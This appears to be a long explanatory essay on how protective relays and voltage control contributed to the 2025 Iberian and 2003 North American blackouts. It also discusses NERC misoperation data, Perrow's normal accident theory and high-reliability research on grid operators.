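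The swings had also pulled the voltage down at times, so operators had switched out some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. They now needed the reactors back, but staff had to connect each one by hand. By 12:32, about 58 percent of the grid's reactor capacity was in service.

Nothing looked alarming at that moment, as the voltage was below 420 kilovolts and the swings had died away. During the next 57 seconds, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and their absorption of reactive power fell in proportion. Another 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar generation was lost. Demand on local networks rose by 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop panels tripped and their owners began to draw from the grid.

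Three groups of larger trips followed.

| Time | Place | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 megawatts |

In Granada, a single transformer tripped. It connected several solar and wind plants to the 400-kilovolt grid and had been absorbing 165 Mvar. Red Eléctrica reports that the voltage there was below 418 kilovolts before the trip and reached 424 after it. The Badajoz plants disconnected 19 seconds later, at two substations about a third of a second apart. The third group of losses began within another second.

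By 12:33:18 Spain had lost more than 2,500 megawatts, counting the small plants and the extra demand. The voltage then rose sharply across the south, and many generators tripped. A second later the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21, which kept the collapse from spreading north. The last link, a direct-current cable, opened at 12:33:24.

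No generator in Portugal tripped before 12:33:18. Portugal had similar weather to Spain and a high share of renewables, but its upper voltage limit was 420 kilovolts and its wind and solar plants above 1 megawatt helped control voltage. Bialek takes this as evidence that Spain's voltage control was at fault, not renewable power itself. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first disturbances and the heaviest concentration of solar plants were in Spain.

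### Why load shedding could not help

The loss of generation also left too little power to meet demand, so the frequency fell. Both countries have schemes that automatically disconnect load when this happens. In Spain, the first step, at 49.5 hertz, disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at pumped-storage power stations. The second, at 49.3 hertz, disconnected another 588 megawatts, and from 49 hertz the scheme began to disconnect industrial and other customers. The expert panel found that the schemes worked as required.

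The relays in these schemes measure frequency, and they correctly detected that generation was short. But most customers' equipment contains motors and other coils that absorb reactive power. Disconnecting it meant that less reactive power was absorbed and the lines were more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose again and tripped more generators. Red Eléctrica reports that this spread the voltage problem from the south into the northern half of the country.

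In Cleveland in 2003, load shedding also responded to a real shortage but did not keep up with the loss of generation. In Spain, it made the cause of the shortage worse. But according to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking the shedding would not have prevented the blackout. By the time the first step operated, the cascade had already disconnected too many generators.

### Which trips broke the rules

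The panel concluded that many protection settings "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs". These are two separate problems, and its briefing gives no count for either.

The most detailed public list of individual trips is Red Eléctrica's from June 2025. It calls for some caution because the operator has an interest in finding other companies' plants at fault. Its megawatt total for the third group is also slightly lower than the panel's.

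| Trip | Power | What is known | Judged against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granada transformer | 355 MW | overvoltage protection acted on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side | outside the rules, in Red Eléctrica's view |
| Badajoz, first substation | 582 MW | cause unknown in October 2025 | Red Eléctrica objects to the solar thermal trip and lacks data on the photovoltaic one |
| Badajoz, second substation | 145 MW | cause unknown in October 2025 | outside the rules, in Red Eléctrica's view |
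| Seville collector station | 550 MW | the trip began at the generators' end of the connecting line | outside the rules, in Red Eléctrica's view |
| Cáceres solar plant | 37.5 MW | the owner reported a voltage below the 253 kilovolts that such plants must withstand for an hour | outside the rules, in Red Eléctrica's view |
| Smaller trips in Segovia, Huelva and Badajoz | 247 MW | no measurements at the connection point for most of them | unexplained |
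| Rooftop and other very small solar | uncertain | inverter makers' data show trips on overvoltage | probably within the rules |

Later inquiry has filled some gaps. Bialek, who draws on the panel's final report, attributes both Badajoz trips to overvoltage. He writes that the panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the third group, which totalled 928 megawatts. According to Red Eléctrica (2026), the final report confirms at least nine incorrect disconnections. Digital Substation counts at least ten that broke the requirements.

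It is also uncertain whether all the devices followed their settings. At Granada an overvoltage element acted, and no investigator has reported a defect in it. But EPRI notes that many of the devices that tripped early had no high-resolution measurements, and that some of the slower control-room data may be misleading. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that the panel cautioned that the first Badajoz trip could already have influenced the 435.4 kilovolts recorded for it, because of how the instruments average and time-stamp the voltage.

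The rules set voltage limits at the point of connection to the public grid, which in the Granada case was on the 400-kilovolt side of the transformer. The protection instead measured the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side. A transformer of this kind has a tap changer, a mechanical switch that alters the ratio between the two sides in steps and responds with a delay to limit wear.

Suppose the grid is at 390 kilovolts during the swings, and the tap changer has settled at a position that gives 230 kilovolts on the plants' side. If the grid then rises to 418 kilovolts before the tap can move, the plants' side reaches:

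230 × 418 / 390 = 246.5 kilovolts

The first figure is well within the operating range of the Spanish 400-kilovolt grid. The second is above 245 kilovolts, the top of the range for the 220-kilovolt grid. A relay on the plants' side could have followed its setting exactly and still disconnected 355 megawatts at a grid voltage that the rules required the plants to withstand.

Red Eléctrica infers that something like this happened, and it blames the tap position or a slow tap changer, which are the plant owners' responsibility. EPRI accepts the mechanism but attributes more of the problem to the grid. It found voltage changes of more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds, which may have been faster than ordinary tap changers can follow. The transformer and its protection often belong to a third party, and the plants behind it could not correct the voltage themselves because they were held to a fixed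 power factor. Both accounts fit the measurements, but they differ on whether the owners should have prepared for such fast changes or the operator should have prevented them.

Settings that comply with the rules but still harm the grid are harder to find in the record, because nobody reports them as violations. Rooftop solar is the clearest candidate. The panel recommended new requirements for small installations to ride through high voltage, which implies that the existing requirements did not ensure this. Many of the generators that tripped after 12:33:18 probably also had settings of this kind. The voltage was by then above 435 kilovolts and rising, and once it exceeded what a plant was required to withstand, the owner was entitled to protect the equipment.

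### The dispute over responsibility

The panel said it did not intend to assign liability. In June 2025, according to Carbon Brief, a Spanish government inquiry had already blamed conventional power stations for operating errors and the grid operator for "bad planning".

Red Eléctrica responded to the final report in March 2026 by saying it "did not fail". It argued that the panel had not listed its scheduling of power stations among the causes, and that every prior analysis had shown the grid to be secure. Operators plan for the loss of any single large element, and on that day at least nine disconnected wrongly, one after another. The company also stressed that several conventional units had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and cited simulations in which better performance by those units averted the blackout.

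The large utilities, which own many of those units, blame the operator. In June 2026 Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, argued that Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from the conventional machines that control voltage. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) also reports her complaint that the operator had not corrected a structural weakness despite repeated warnings.

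The EPRI review supports parts of this case. Two of the utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it, and EPRI says it does not assign blame. The review found that the number of scheduled voltage-controlling units was the lowest of 2025, that nobody had replaced a generator declared unavailable the night before, and that high voltage had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers in earlier years. Shortly after 11:00 on the morning of the blackout, the voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts within five minutes at some substations, and railway transformers at two substations near Zaragoza tripped while the grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica itself calls this a possible prelude to what came later.

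The plants that under-delivered share the responsibility, but Red Eléctrica was relying on a reactive power service that it had reason to doubt. The operator has said it scheduled the power stations assuming that each would meet its obligations. However, Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports the panel's finding that similar shortfalls in reactive power had occurred in Spain before. The rules also counted a unit as adequate if it met the requirement in 75 percent of the five-minute samples in each hour, and a unit that fell short paid no penalty.

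The rule-makers were also involved. A proposed update that would have brought renewable plants into active voltage control was still awaiting approval on the day of the blackout. According to EPRI, the regulator, the CNMC, had interpreted Spanish rules as allowing continuous operation at 435 kilovolts. The CNMC also had three experts on the panel, and Red Eléctrica had one.

The CNMC must now decide who broke the law. In April 2026 it opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" breaches, including in how it scheduled generation. It also opened five proceedings against each of the big generating companies over alleged "serious" breaches. In May it extended the proceedings to the renewables sector. Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known.

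In October the regulator criticised Red Eléctrica again, this time over the restoration of supply. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, describes a CNMC report of 30 September that does not analyse the causes of the blackout. The CNMC called the restoration "swift and effective", but found that nobody had fully tested the procedure and that some of the power stations meant to restart the grid were unavailable when needed.

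## The view that the settings were wrong and can be corrected

After the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, investigators recommended changing the limits at which equipment disconnects. This fits how protection engineers generally think about relays. A relay is meant to clear faults and protect equipment. If it trips a healthy line, the engineer who set it probably didn't account for a load condition that could occur on the line, and the solution is a better setting.

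NERC took this position on zone 3 in *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, its final investigation report, published in July 2004. NERC found that many of the relays that tripped in the cascade were set without enough margin above their lines' emergency ratings. An overload lasting a few seconds does not heat a conductor dangerously, so NERC concluded that these lines should have stayed in service. It wanted engineers to set each relay for "the specific condition of concern", such as a fault.

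### Why engineers accept some unneeded trips

Zone 3 has a long reach so that the relay can clear a fault when a breaker sticks. If the fault persists, the current can destroy a transformer, and the utility may wait more than a year for a replacement. An unneeded trip normally does much less harm, because operators run the grid so that it keeps working after losing any single line, and they can usually put a healthy line back quickly.

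The riskiest misoperation of 2024 in ReliabilityFirst's region was a failure to trip. Protection did not disconnect a generator on the 345-kilovolt grid during a fault, because of an error staff had left after working on the equipment. The case scored 0.94 out of 1 for risk because the fault could have damaged the generator.

A simple calculation shows why a bias towards tripping can be a considered choice. Suppose a missed fault costs 50 times as much as an unneeded trip, and let p be the probability that a given reading comes from a fault. Tripping is the cheaper choice on average if:

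50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. An engineer who accepts these figures should let the relay trip on readings that are usually harmless. But the ratio of 50 describes an ordinary day. When the grid has already lost several lines, an unneeded trip may do as much harm as a missed fault, and tripping would then be justified only if p exceeded 50 percent. A relay with a fixed setting cannot make that adjustment, so engineers instead estimate the heaviest load the line might have to carry in an emergency and keep that load outside the trip region.

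### Resetting the 345-kilovolt line

NERC's investigators recommended that zone 3 relays not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's emergency current rating, at 85 percent voltage and a load angle of 30 degrees. FERC made a very similar load test mandatory in 2010.

The hypothetical 345-kilovolt line from the account of 2003, with a zone 3 circle that extends 110 ohms at 85 degrees, fails this test. If its emergency rating is 1,500 MVA, its rated current is 2,510 amperes, and 150 percent of that is 3,765 amperes. At 85 percent of normal, the voltage between each conductor and ground is about 169,300 volts. The relay would measure:

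Z = 169,300 / 3,765 = 45 ohms

At an angle of 30 degrees the circle reaches 63 ohms, so the relay would trip. To stay just outside, the engineer has to shrink the circle until it reaches only 45 ohms in that direction. Its full reach, along the line's own angle, is then:

45 / cos 55° = 78 ohms

The smaller circle tolerates much more load. The table gives the current at which the relay would trip, as a percentage of the line's rated current.

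| Voltage | Load angle | Reach of 110 ohms | Reach of 78 ohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 30 degrees | 126 | 176 |
| 85 percent | 30 degrees | 107 | 150 |
| 80 percent | 30 degrees | 101 | 141 |
| 85 percent | 45 degrees | 80 | 112 |

With the original setting, the relay could trip the line below its rated current if the load was reactive enough. The new setting prevents that in every row, but the margin depends on the test conditions. At a load angle of 45 degrees, which some lines reach, most of the 50 percent margin is gone.

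This margin reduces backup cover. Suppose the line has an impedance of 40 ohms and the next line has 50. If no other current feeds in at the substation between them, a reach of 110 ohms covers the whole of the next line with 20 ohms to spare, while a reach of 78 ohms covers only about three-quarters of it. If other lines feed in as much current as the first line carries, each ohm beyond the substation counts double. The 110-ohm reach then covers 70 percent of the next line, and the 78-ohm reach covers 38 percent.

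Faults behind a transformer are also harder to reach, and the relay at Sammis had its long reach to cover one. If a 25-ohm transformer is connected at the far substation, with the same extra current, a fault on its other side appears at 40 + 2 × 25 = 90 ohms, which is inside the old circle but outside the new one. If a breaker there sticks, the fault may continue until other relays disconnect the lines that supply the extra current. The reading then falls to 65 ohms, inside the new circle, but the transformer has carried fault current for longer.

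Owners can replace much of this backup protection with other equipment. A second set of relays at the far substation, and a scheme that opens the surrounding breakers when one sticks, clear the fault without a distant relay. *Third zone revisited* (Horowitz and Phadke, 2006) describes when zone 3 is appropriate and when owners can remove it without making protection less reliable. An engineer can also keep the 110-ohm reach and cut the load area out of the circle. The relay still detects solid short circuits at the full distance, but it may miss faults with enough resistance to resemble load.

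NERC asked owners to check every zone 3 relay on lines of 230 kilovolts and above by the end of September 2004, and to reset, upgrade or replace the unsuitable ones by the end of 2005. An owner who wanted to keep a setting outside the recommended limits could submit a justification, which a NERC committee would review for any added risk of a cascade.

### Northern Jutland, December 2015

The original reach on the 345-kilovolt line had a defensible purpose, but some settings are mistakes. Over the Christmas holidays of 2015, parts of Northern Jutland in Denmark lost power three times in two days because of the relays on their supply transformers. Bak, Lind Hansen and Nissen (2018), in *Distance protection in 150/60 kV transformer 60 kV feeders*, found that the relays in the first blackout operated "precisely as being (erroneously) set".

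That blackout began at the Bredkær substation, where two transformers in parallel connect the 150-kilovolt grid to the local 60-kilovolt network. A consultant had set up new digital relays there in the summer, with one group of settings for when a single transformer was running and another for when both were. With both running, each relay measures only half the current that feeds a fault, so the fault appears twice as far away. The settings for two transformers compensated by extending the reach of the outermost zone from 40 to 80 ohms.

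The doubling made sense for faults but not for load. If one of two transformers trips, the other takes over its current, which roughly halves the impedance that the remaining relay measures. Bak and colleagues conclude that the reach should have been halved when both transformers were running.

On the evening of 28 December, wind farms were sending power from the local network up to the grid. The first transformer was carrying only about a third of its rated current, at normal voltage. Its relay measured 110.5 ohms at an angle of 45 degrees, which is about 78 ohms of resistance and 78 of reactance. The relay's zone was a square extending to 80 ohms on each axis, so the reading was just inside the corner. The relay had a cut-out for load, but the cut-out covered angles only up to 45 degrees, and the reading was right at that limit. After 4.5 seconds the relay tripped the transformer.

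The second transformer picked up the load, and its relay's reading fell to 64.5 ohms, well inside the square. The settings for a single transformer would have excluded this reading, but the relay switched to them 0.16 seconds after it had tripped. The northern part of the Vendsyssel district lost power.

Two days later the owner, Nordenergi, did not yet know what had gone wrong. The Dybvad substation had similar relays, set up by the same consultant, so staff decided to turn off their distance function and rely on a simpler overcurrent function. The relays were designed to switch over when the voltage was missing, so staff disconnected the voltage measurement. But the loose cables picked up electrical noise, which at moments was strong enough for a relay to accept it as a real voltage and turn the distance function back on. A tiny voltage divided by an ordinary load current gives an impedance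 close to zero, which looks like a short circuit right beside the relay. The relay tripped the first transformer after half a second.

The second transformer's current then rose from 84 to 180 amperes, above the 100 amperes needed for its distance function to act. Its relay tripped at once because someone had mistyped the delay for one zone as 0.00 seconds instead of infinite, which would have disabled that zone. Eastern Vendsyssel lost power at 04:48, and again at 09:38 after staff had put both transformers back into service.

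These cases strongly support the engineers' view. At Bredkær, the 40-ohm setting would have excluded both readings that caused trips, though it would have shortened the relay's reach for distant faults when both transformers were running. No reasonable trade-off requires a transformer to trip at a third of its rated current. Bak and colleagues recommend that engineers match the outermost zone to the angle of the load as well as its size, consider using one well-chosen group of settings, and test every active function before putting a relay into service. They also compare the Bredkær blackout with the 2003 blackout because in both, the outermost zone did not allow for the load that the equipment might carry. The comparison holds only in part, because the Sammis-Star line was far above its emergency rating when it tripped, and shortening its relay's reach would have removed backup protection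 that its engineers had wanted.

### The misoperation rate

North American owners report every misoperation and its cause, which gives the engineers some evidence that correction works. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) contains five years of totals. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of all operations.

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
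| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4 percent |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7 percent |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5 percent |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3 percent |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6 percent |

NERC finds the drop in 2024 statistically significant. Incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes of misoperations. Incorrect settings alone accounted for 26 percent of misoperations in 2024. According to ReliabilityFirst, this category includes settings based on an inaccurate model of the grid. Human error as a whole accounted for 43 percent, which also includes errors in design and logic and mistakes that staff left behind after working on equipment.

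Regional figures for 2025 are in a similar range. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the western grid that quarter, a rate of 4.3 percent. In the Midwest, the rate fell to nearly 6 percent in 2024, the lowest in six years. Bernhagen, the manager of reliability performance at the regional body there, reports in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* that it projected a similar rate for 2025.

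Part of the improvement comes from a rise in operations, which the misoperation rate is divided by. Between 2023 and 2024, misoperations fell by 3 percent while operations rose by 8 percent. If operations had stayed at their 2023 level, the 2024 rate would have been 6.1 percent. Lightning and other bad weather cause many faults, and relays clear most of them correctly, so a stormy year can lower the rate even if nobody improves any settings.

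The Northeast shows the opposite effect. Its misoperations rose from 145 to 191 in 2024 while its operations fell, which pushed the rate from about 8 to 12 percent. NERC attributes the extra misoperations partly to flooding, to equipment that misoperated again before its owner repaired it, and to a change in what one company reported.

### Harmful trips that may not count

The main objection to relying on these figures is that they can leave out trips that spread a blackout, because owners judge each trip against what they intended. The owner of the Sammis-Star relay, for example, could have argued that its long reach was deliberate. ReliabilityFirst's committee of engineers reviews the reports every quarter and suggests corrections, but it notes that owners often choose not to make them, or forget to update a report after finding the cause.

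Even complete reporting would not make the misoperation rate a good measure of cascades. Counting the Sammis-Star trip and the thirteen later zone 3 trips of August 2003 as misoperations in the 2024 totals would raise the rate from 5.60 to 5.67 percent, a smaller change than the normal variation from year to year.

NERC's risk score for misoperations addresses this only partly. It combines the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of misoperation, so a failure on an important line scores higher than one on a minor line. But it rates each misoperation separately and leaves out how many other relays have the same weakness and how stressed the grid was at the time. The typical score has hardly changed in five years.

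Engineers can reasonably reply that a zone 3 trip on load fits the definition, which covers operating when not required, including when there is no fault. Now that a mandatory standard requires a load margin, an owner would also find it hard to claim that such a trip was intended. More importantly, engineers can find a bad setting before it causes a trip. The review that NERC requested in 2004 compared settings with a calculated load, so it could identify a dangerous relay that had never operated.

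Investigators also study large disturbances separately from the routine count. NERC reports 60 transmission-related events in 2024 that met its criteria for analysis, down from 70 in 2023. Misoperations occurred in 34 of the 2024 events and 46 of the 2023 events. This suggests that reducing misoperations helps prevent larger disturbances, although two years are too few to establish a trend. The other 26 events in 2024 had no associated misoperation. Some of them may have involved harmful trips that owners judged correct, but the totals alone don't show whether any did.

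The reply is strongest for equipment that already has a written margin and an owner who must report, and weaker for the growing amount of customer-owned equipment. In a summary of NERC's 2026 reliability report, the American Public Power Association (2026) writes that data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts during 2025, and many more times by over 100 megawatts. If their backup systems did this automatically, as in Virginia in 2024, the misoperation count would not include it, because the count covers only protection that grid and generator owners report. NERC proposes to register the largest of these customers as "Computational Load Entities" and write mandatory standards for them, following the same approach as its response to zone 3.

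## Perrow's view: accidents built into the structure of the system

Correcting settings works if engineers can find the dangerous ones before they contribute to a blackout. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, doubted that anyone could find every such hidden danger in some technologies. He began studying the question after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. The accident combined four failures that the operators could easily have handled separately. His normal accident theory holds that systems with a certain structure will sometimes have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

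*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), the expanded edition of a 1984 book, does not use "normal" to mean frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow assumes that every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, materials and surroundings. Designers provide backups and alarms for such failures, but they cannot provide for every combination. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but nobody can study them all.

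In Perrow's terms, an interaction is linear if it follows the planned sequence of operation or is easy to see. When a machine halfway along an assembly line stops, the later stations run out of work and everyone knows why. An interaction is complex if it follows an unplanned or rarely used path and people cannot immediately understand it. In one of his examples, a tanker scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, where its vapour exploded. The crew could not have known that a slight jolt had connected the tank to the engine room.

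Coupling describes how much time and slack people have once something goes wrong. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A tightly coupled process cannot wait, and its steps must happen in a fixed order. People have few chances to improvise there, so they depend mostly on safeguards designers built in beforehand.

Perrow's conclusion requires both complexity and tight coupling. Complexity makes it likely that some unforeseen combination of small failures will eventually get past the safeguards. Tight coupling then spreads the damage before operators can work out what is happening. Operators of a complex but loosely coupled system have time to recover. A tightly coupled but linear system may fail quickly, but designers can foresee how and guard against it.

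The accidents are inevitable only as long as the structure stays the same. Perrow credits air traffic control with reducing both its complexity and its coupling. Germany made a similar change when it replaced the single shared limit in the 50.2-hertz rule with a slope, which gave the grid slack it had lacked.

### How the theory applies to protection

Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On* that power grids are tightly coupled because production has to match consumption at every moment and storing electricity is rarely economical. Protective relays make the coupling tighter because they act too fast for any operator to intervene.

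Physics adds to this. Perrow (2007), in *The Next Catastrophe*, stresses that electricity flows along whatever paths the relays have left open, even if it overloads them. If n identical lines share a flow equally and one of them trips, the load on each remaining line rises by:

1 / (n − 1)

Suppose four such lines carry 2,400 megawatts, or 600 each. After the first trip, the other three carry 800 megawatts each. After the second, the remaining two carry 1,200 each, and after the third, the last line carries all 2,400. Each loss is harder to absorb than the one before, so the grid becomes more tightly coupled during a cascade. The coupling is looser when demand is low because, as Brown points out, one power station can then easily replace another.

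Backup relays also connect lines that their owners otherwise treat as separate. Engineers deliberately gave the Sammis-Star relay a long reach, but that reach meant outages elsewhere could trip a healthy line. Perrow's definition covers such cases because it includes intended connections that operate so rarely that people forget them.

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists eight traits of complex systems. At least five of them have clear examples in the blackouts and near misses since 2003.

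| Trait | Example |
|---|---|
| Common-mode connections | thousands of German solar inverters had the same frequency limit |
| Feedback loops | each Spanish plant that tripped on high voltage raised the voltage further |
| Multiple, interacting controls | load shedding in Spain responded to low frequency and worsened the high voltage |
| Indirect information | a distance relay infers a short circuit from the ratio of voltage to current |
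| Limited understanding | planners in the United States had not studied the sudden loss of many data centres |

Indirect information was also a problem in control rooms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Electrical Blackouts* quotes the 2003 Task Force's finding that most control facilities lacked direct voltage and current readings for some of the equipment they needed to watch. Some filled the gaps with a computer program called a state estimator.

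### Where Perrow placed power grids

Perrow's encyclopedia article also charts the systems most vulnerable to such accidents, with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other. It puts nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft in the corner for tight coupling and complex interactions, and power grids, dams and rail transport in the corner for tight coupling and linear interactions. In linear systems, Perrow expects mostly "component failure accidents", in which something breaks in an understandable way and better work could have prevented it. According to the chart, the engineers who want to correct relay settings have the right approach for power grids.

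The chart is only a rough guide, because Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree and is not fully consistent in how he classifies systems. Marine transport is in the linear half of the chart, but the article's opening sentence lists it among the complex systems.

Perrow's view of the grid also changed. In a postscript to the 1999 edition of his book, he discussed the risk that computers would misread the year 2000. Brown reports that Perrow thought this could be the "quintessential Normal Accident", with small failures cascading through interdependent systems such as electric power. Perrow criticized NERC for declaring the industry ready when it meant only that utilities could cope with the problems. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* quotes his prediction that the date would be "a kind of test of the robustness of societies".

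The date passed quietly. In the encyclopedia article, Perrow conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Failures had occurred at many power plants and elsewhere but had not combined. He also credited the extensive repairs made beforehand, so the episode is weak evidence of what an unprepared grid would have done.

By 2007, in *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow was calling the grid "tightly coupled, as well as interactively complex". The book presents the August 2003 blackout as a string of small, independent errors. It begins with an engineer at the regional coordinator MISO going to lunch without switching the state estimator back on, and continues with FirstEnergy's failed alarms and power lines touching trees. Perrow's list of errors does not include the zone 3 relays.

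Perrow writes that normal accidents on the grid are quite rare and that simple overloads are a much more likely cause of failure. During the 1990s, US demand grew by 35 percent and capacity by only 18 percent, and he says nobody needs "a fancy theory" to explain large failures under those conditions. He found it more striking how reliable the grid had been before deregulation.

Perrow blames deregulation for tightening the coupling. Drawing on an article by the science writer Eric Lerner, he argues that traders began sending large amounts of power over long distances, through connections utilities had built mainly for emergencies. In 2000, the frequency with which operators had to relieve overloaded lines rose sixfold within two months. He also counts 41 major outages in the first half of the 1990s and 58 in the second. This is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap this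 large about one time in ten if outages occur independently.

The chart and the later book may each fit a different part of 14 August 2003. During the afternoon, software faults, missing information and tree contacts combined in ways that baffled the operators. Brown considers this confusion a hallmark of a normal accident. Few people had expected trouble, and NERC's assessment for that summer did not list Ohio as an area of particular concern, according to lecture slides from Texas A&M University (2025) by an engineer who visited FirstEnergy for the US government the week after the blackout.

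After 16:05:57, the sequence was fast but much simpler, at least until the large power swings began. A line tripped, its load moved to other lines, and their relays tripped them too. Protection engineers already knew that heavy load at low voltage could trip zone 3. This part of the blackout fits the linear corner of the chart.

Perrow's strictest definition would probably exclude the 2003 blackout. In a normal accident, Perrow (2012) writes in *Getting to Catastrophe*, "everyone tries very hard to play safe", but two or more failures still interact unexpectedly. He says Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents because of management failures, including ignored warnings at Fukushima, and that complexity and coupling only made such disasters worse. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy had neglected to trim trees near its lines, and Perrow himself blames its maintenance cuts. The Iberian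 blackout is hard to fit within the definition for the same reason, since high voltage had repeatedly disconnected equipment in Spain in earlier years.

### Whether a relay that works as set has failed

Perrow defines a system accident as one that involves interacting failures, but the relays that spread the 2003 blackout operated as they were set. Whether the spread of the blackout fits his definition depends on whether operating as set can count as a failure.

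They do fit if a poor setting counts as a design failure, one of the kinds of failure Perrow lists. In that case, the Sammis-Star relay contributed a design failure that combined with the other failures of that afternoon. His account of Three Mile Island supports this broad reading. The instruments there gave correct but misleading indications, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. He treats both as part of a system accident.

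The opposite answer is that the relay did not fail, because its engineers chose the long reach for a good reason and it worked as they intended. Calling the setting a failure after the blackout relies on hindsight. Perrow himself criticizes investigators for blaming whatever conditions they find after an accident without checking plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Many relays with long reaches had run for years without causing a blackout. If every part that contributes to an accident counts as having failed, the theory's claim that accidents come from failures is true by definition. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) avoids this problem by allowing that parts which have not failed can also interact unsafely.

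The broad reading is closer to how Perrow used his theory, but it makes the theory less useful for explaining relay trips. To call the setting a design failure, an investigator first has to know what the protection should have achieved for the grid as a whole. Complexity and coupling help explain why the engineers might not have foreseen the trip and why nobody could stop its effects in time, but they do not define that goal.

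Germany's 50.2-hertz rule is even harder to fit into Perrow's view. The only design failure was the rule itself, and engineers found it with simple addition. A blackout caused by the rule would have been a preventable accident in a tightly coupled system, even though many devices were involved.

### Backup as a source of accidents

Perrow's best-known practical claim is that safety devices can cause accidents. Adding a backup adds parts and connections, which create new ways for failures to combine. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that extra components were both the main defence against failures with a common cause and the main source of them. In another of Perrow's examples, a short circuit in a safety device's testing circuit drained the power of a Ranger spacecraft before it reached the Moon. From this, an engineer concluded that more redundancy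 makes it more likely that a device will act when it should not.

Suppose two relays can each trip a line, and each misses one fault in 100 and trips wrongly once in ten years, independently of the other. Together they miss only one fault in 10,000, but they trip the line wrongly about once in five years. Engineers can reduce both errors, compared with a single relay, by installing three relays and tripping the line only when at least two of them operate. The protection then misses about three faults in 10,000, and a wrong trip requires two relays to operate wrongly at the same time.

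Voting does not help with load encroachment, because the relays' errors are no longer independent. Three identical relays on an overloaded line all measure the same low ratio of voltage to current, so all three signal a trip.

Remote backup has this weakness on a larger scale. Suppose four lines run into a substation and each has a zone 3 relay at its far end, so that all four can help if a breaker in the substation fails. If the voltage there sags under heavy load, all four relays' readings move towards their trip regions together. When one relay trips its line, the other three lines pick up the load, which makes their relays more likely to trip too. This strongly supports Perrow's argument and favours removing remote backup where local equipment can do the job.

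Local backup has its own risks, however. At West Akron in 2003, the protection for a stuck breaker opened five lines at once. But having no backup would also be dangerous, as a near miss in Ontario in May 2005 illustrates. Perrow recounts that an operator's switching mistake after routine maintenance short-circuited a 500,000-volt line, and that the circuit breaker took three times as long to open as it should have. Some of the utility's engineers, then on strike, said the grid had been about 18 seconds from a blackout on the scale of 2003. Outside experts confirmed their analysis, though the utility said the outcome proved its system was safe.

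Perrow presents the Ontario case as a warning about complex systems. But engineers install backup for double failures like a short circuit combined with a slow breaker, so they had anticipated this combination even though it was rare. His argument does show that engineers should judge a backup relay by all the conditions that can trip it, as well as by the failure it is there to cover.

### Skilled operators in California

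Researchers in the high reliability school reject the idea that such accidents are inevitable. They study organizations that run hazardous technology with few serious failures, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and grid control rooms. According to Brown, they credit this record to frequent training, good direct information, and authority to act at all levels. They also regard redundancy as a strength, because it gives operators more than one way to succeed.

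California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 severely tested the California Independent System Operator, a new organization that had to keep the grid running after the state had recently split its utilities' functions among competing companies. In *Systems that Should Have Failed*, De Bruijne and van Eeten draw on observations in the operator's control room and on a wider set of more than 130 interviews in electricity, water and telecommunications.

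They report that reserves fell to 1.5 percent on 125 days, but that rolling blackouts occurred on only eight days, for a total of 27 hours. The lost supply equalled at most an hour's electricity for all the homes in the state, which was within the normal range before the reform. Operators improvised, made last-minute informal deals with other companies, and relied on experience when the written procedures no longer fitted.

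This is good evidence that people can manage a tightly coupled grid under great pressure, but it less clearly supports high reliability theory. De Bruijne and van Eeten say both theories would have predicted worse results, since the high reliability school had also expected a fragmented industry to become less reliable. They found signs that the grid was operating closer to failure, with more overloaded lines, and that the organization had gradually redefined its reliability standards to fit the new conditions. Dulac and colleagues object more generally that the systems this school studied were not interactively complex.

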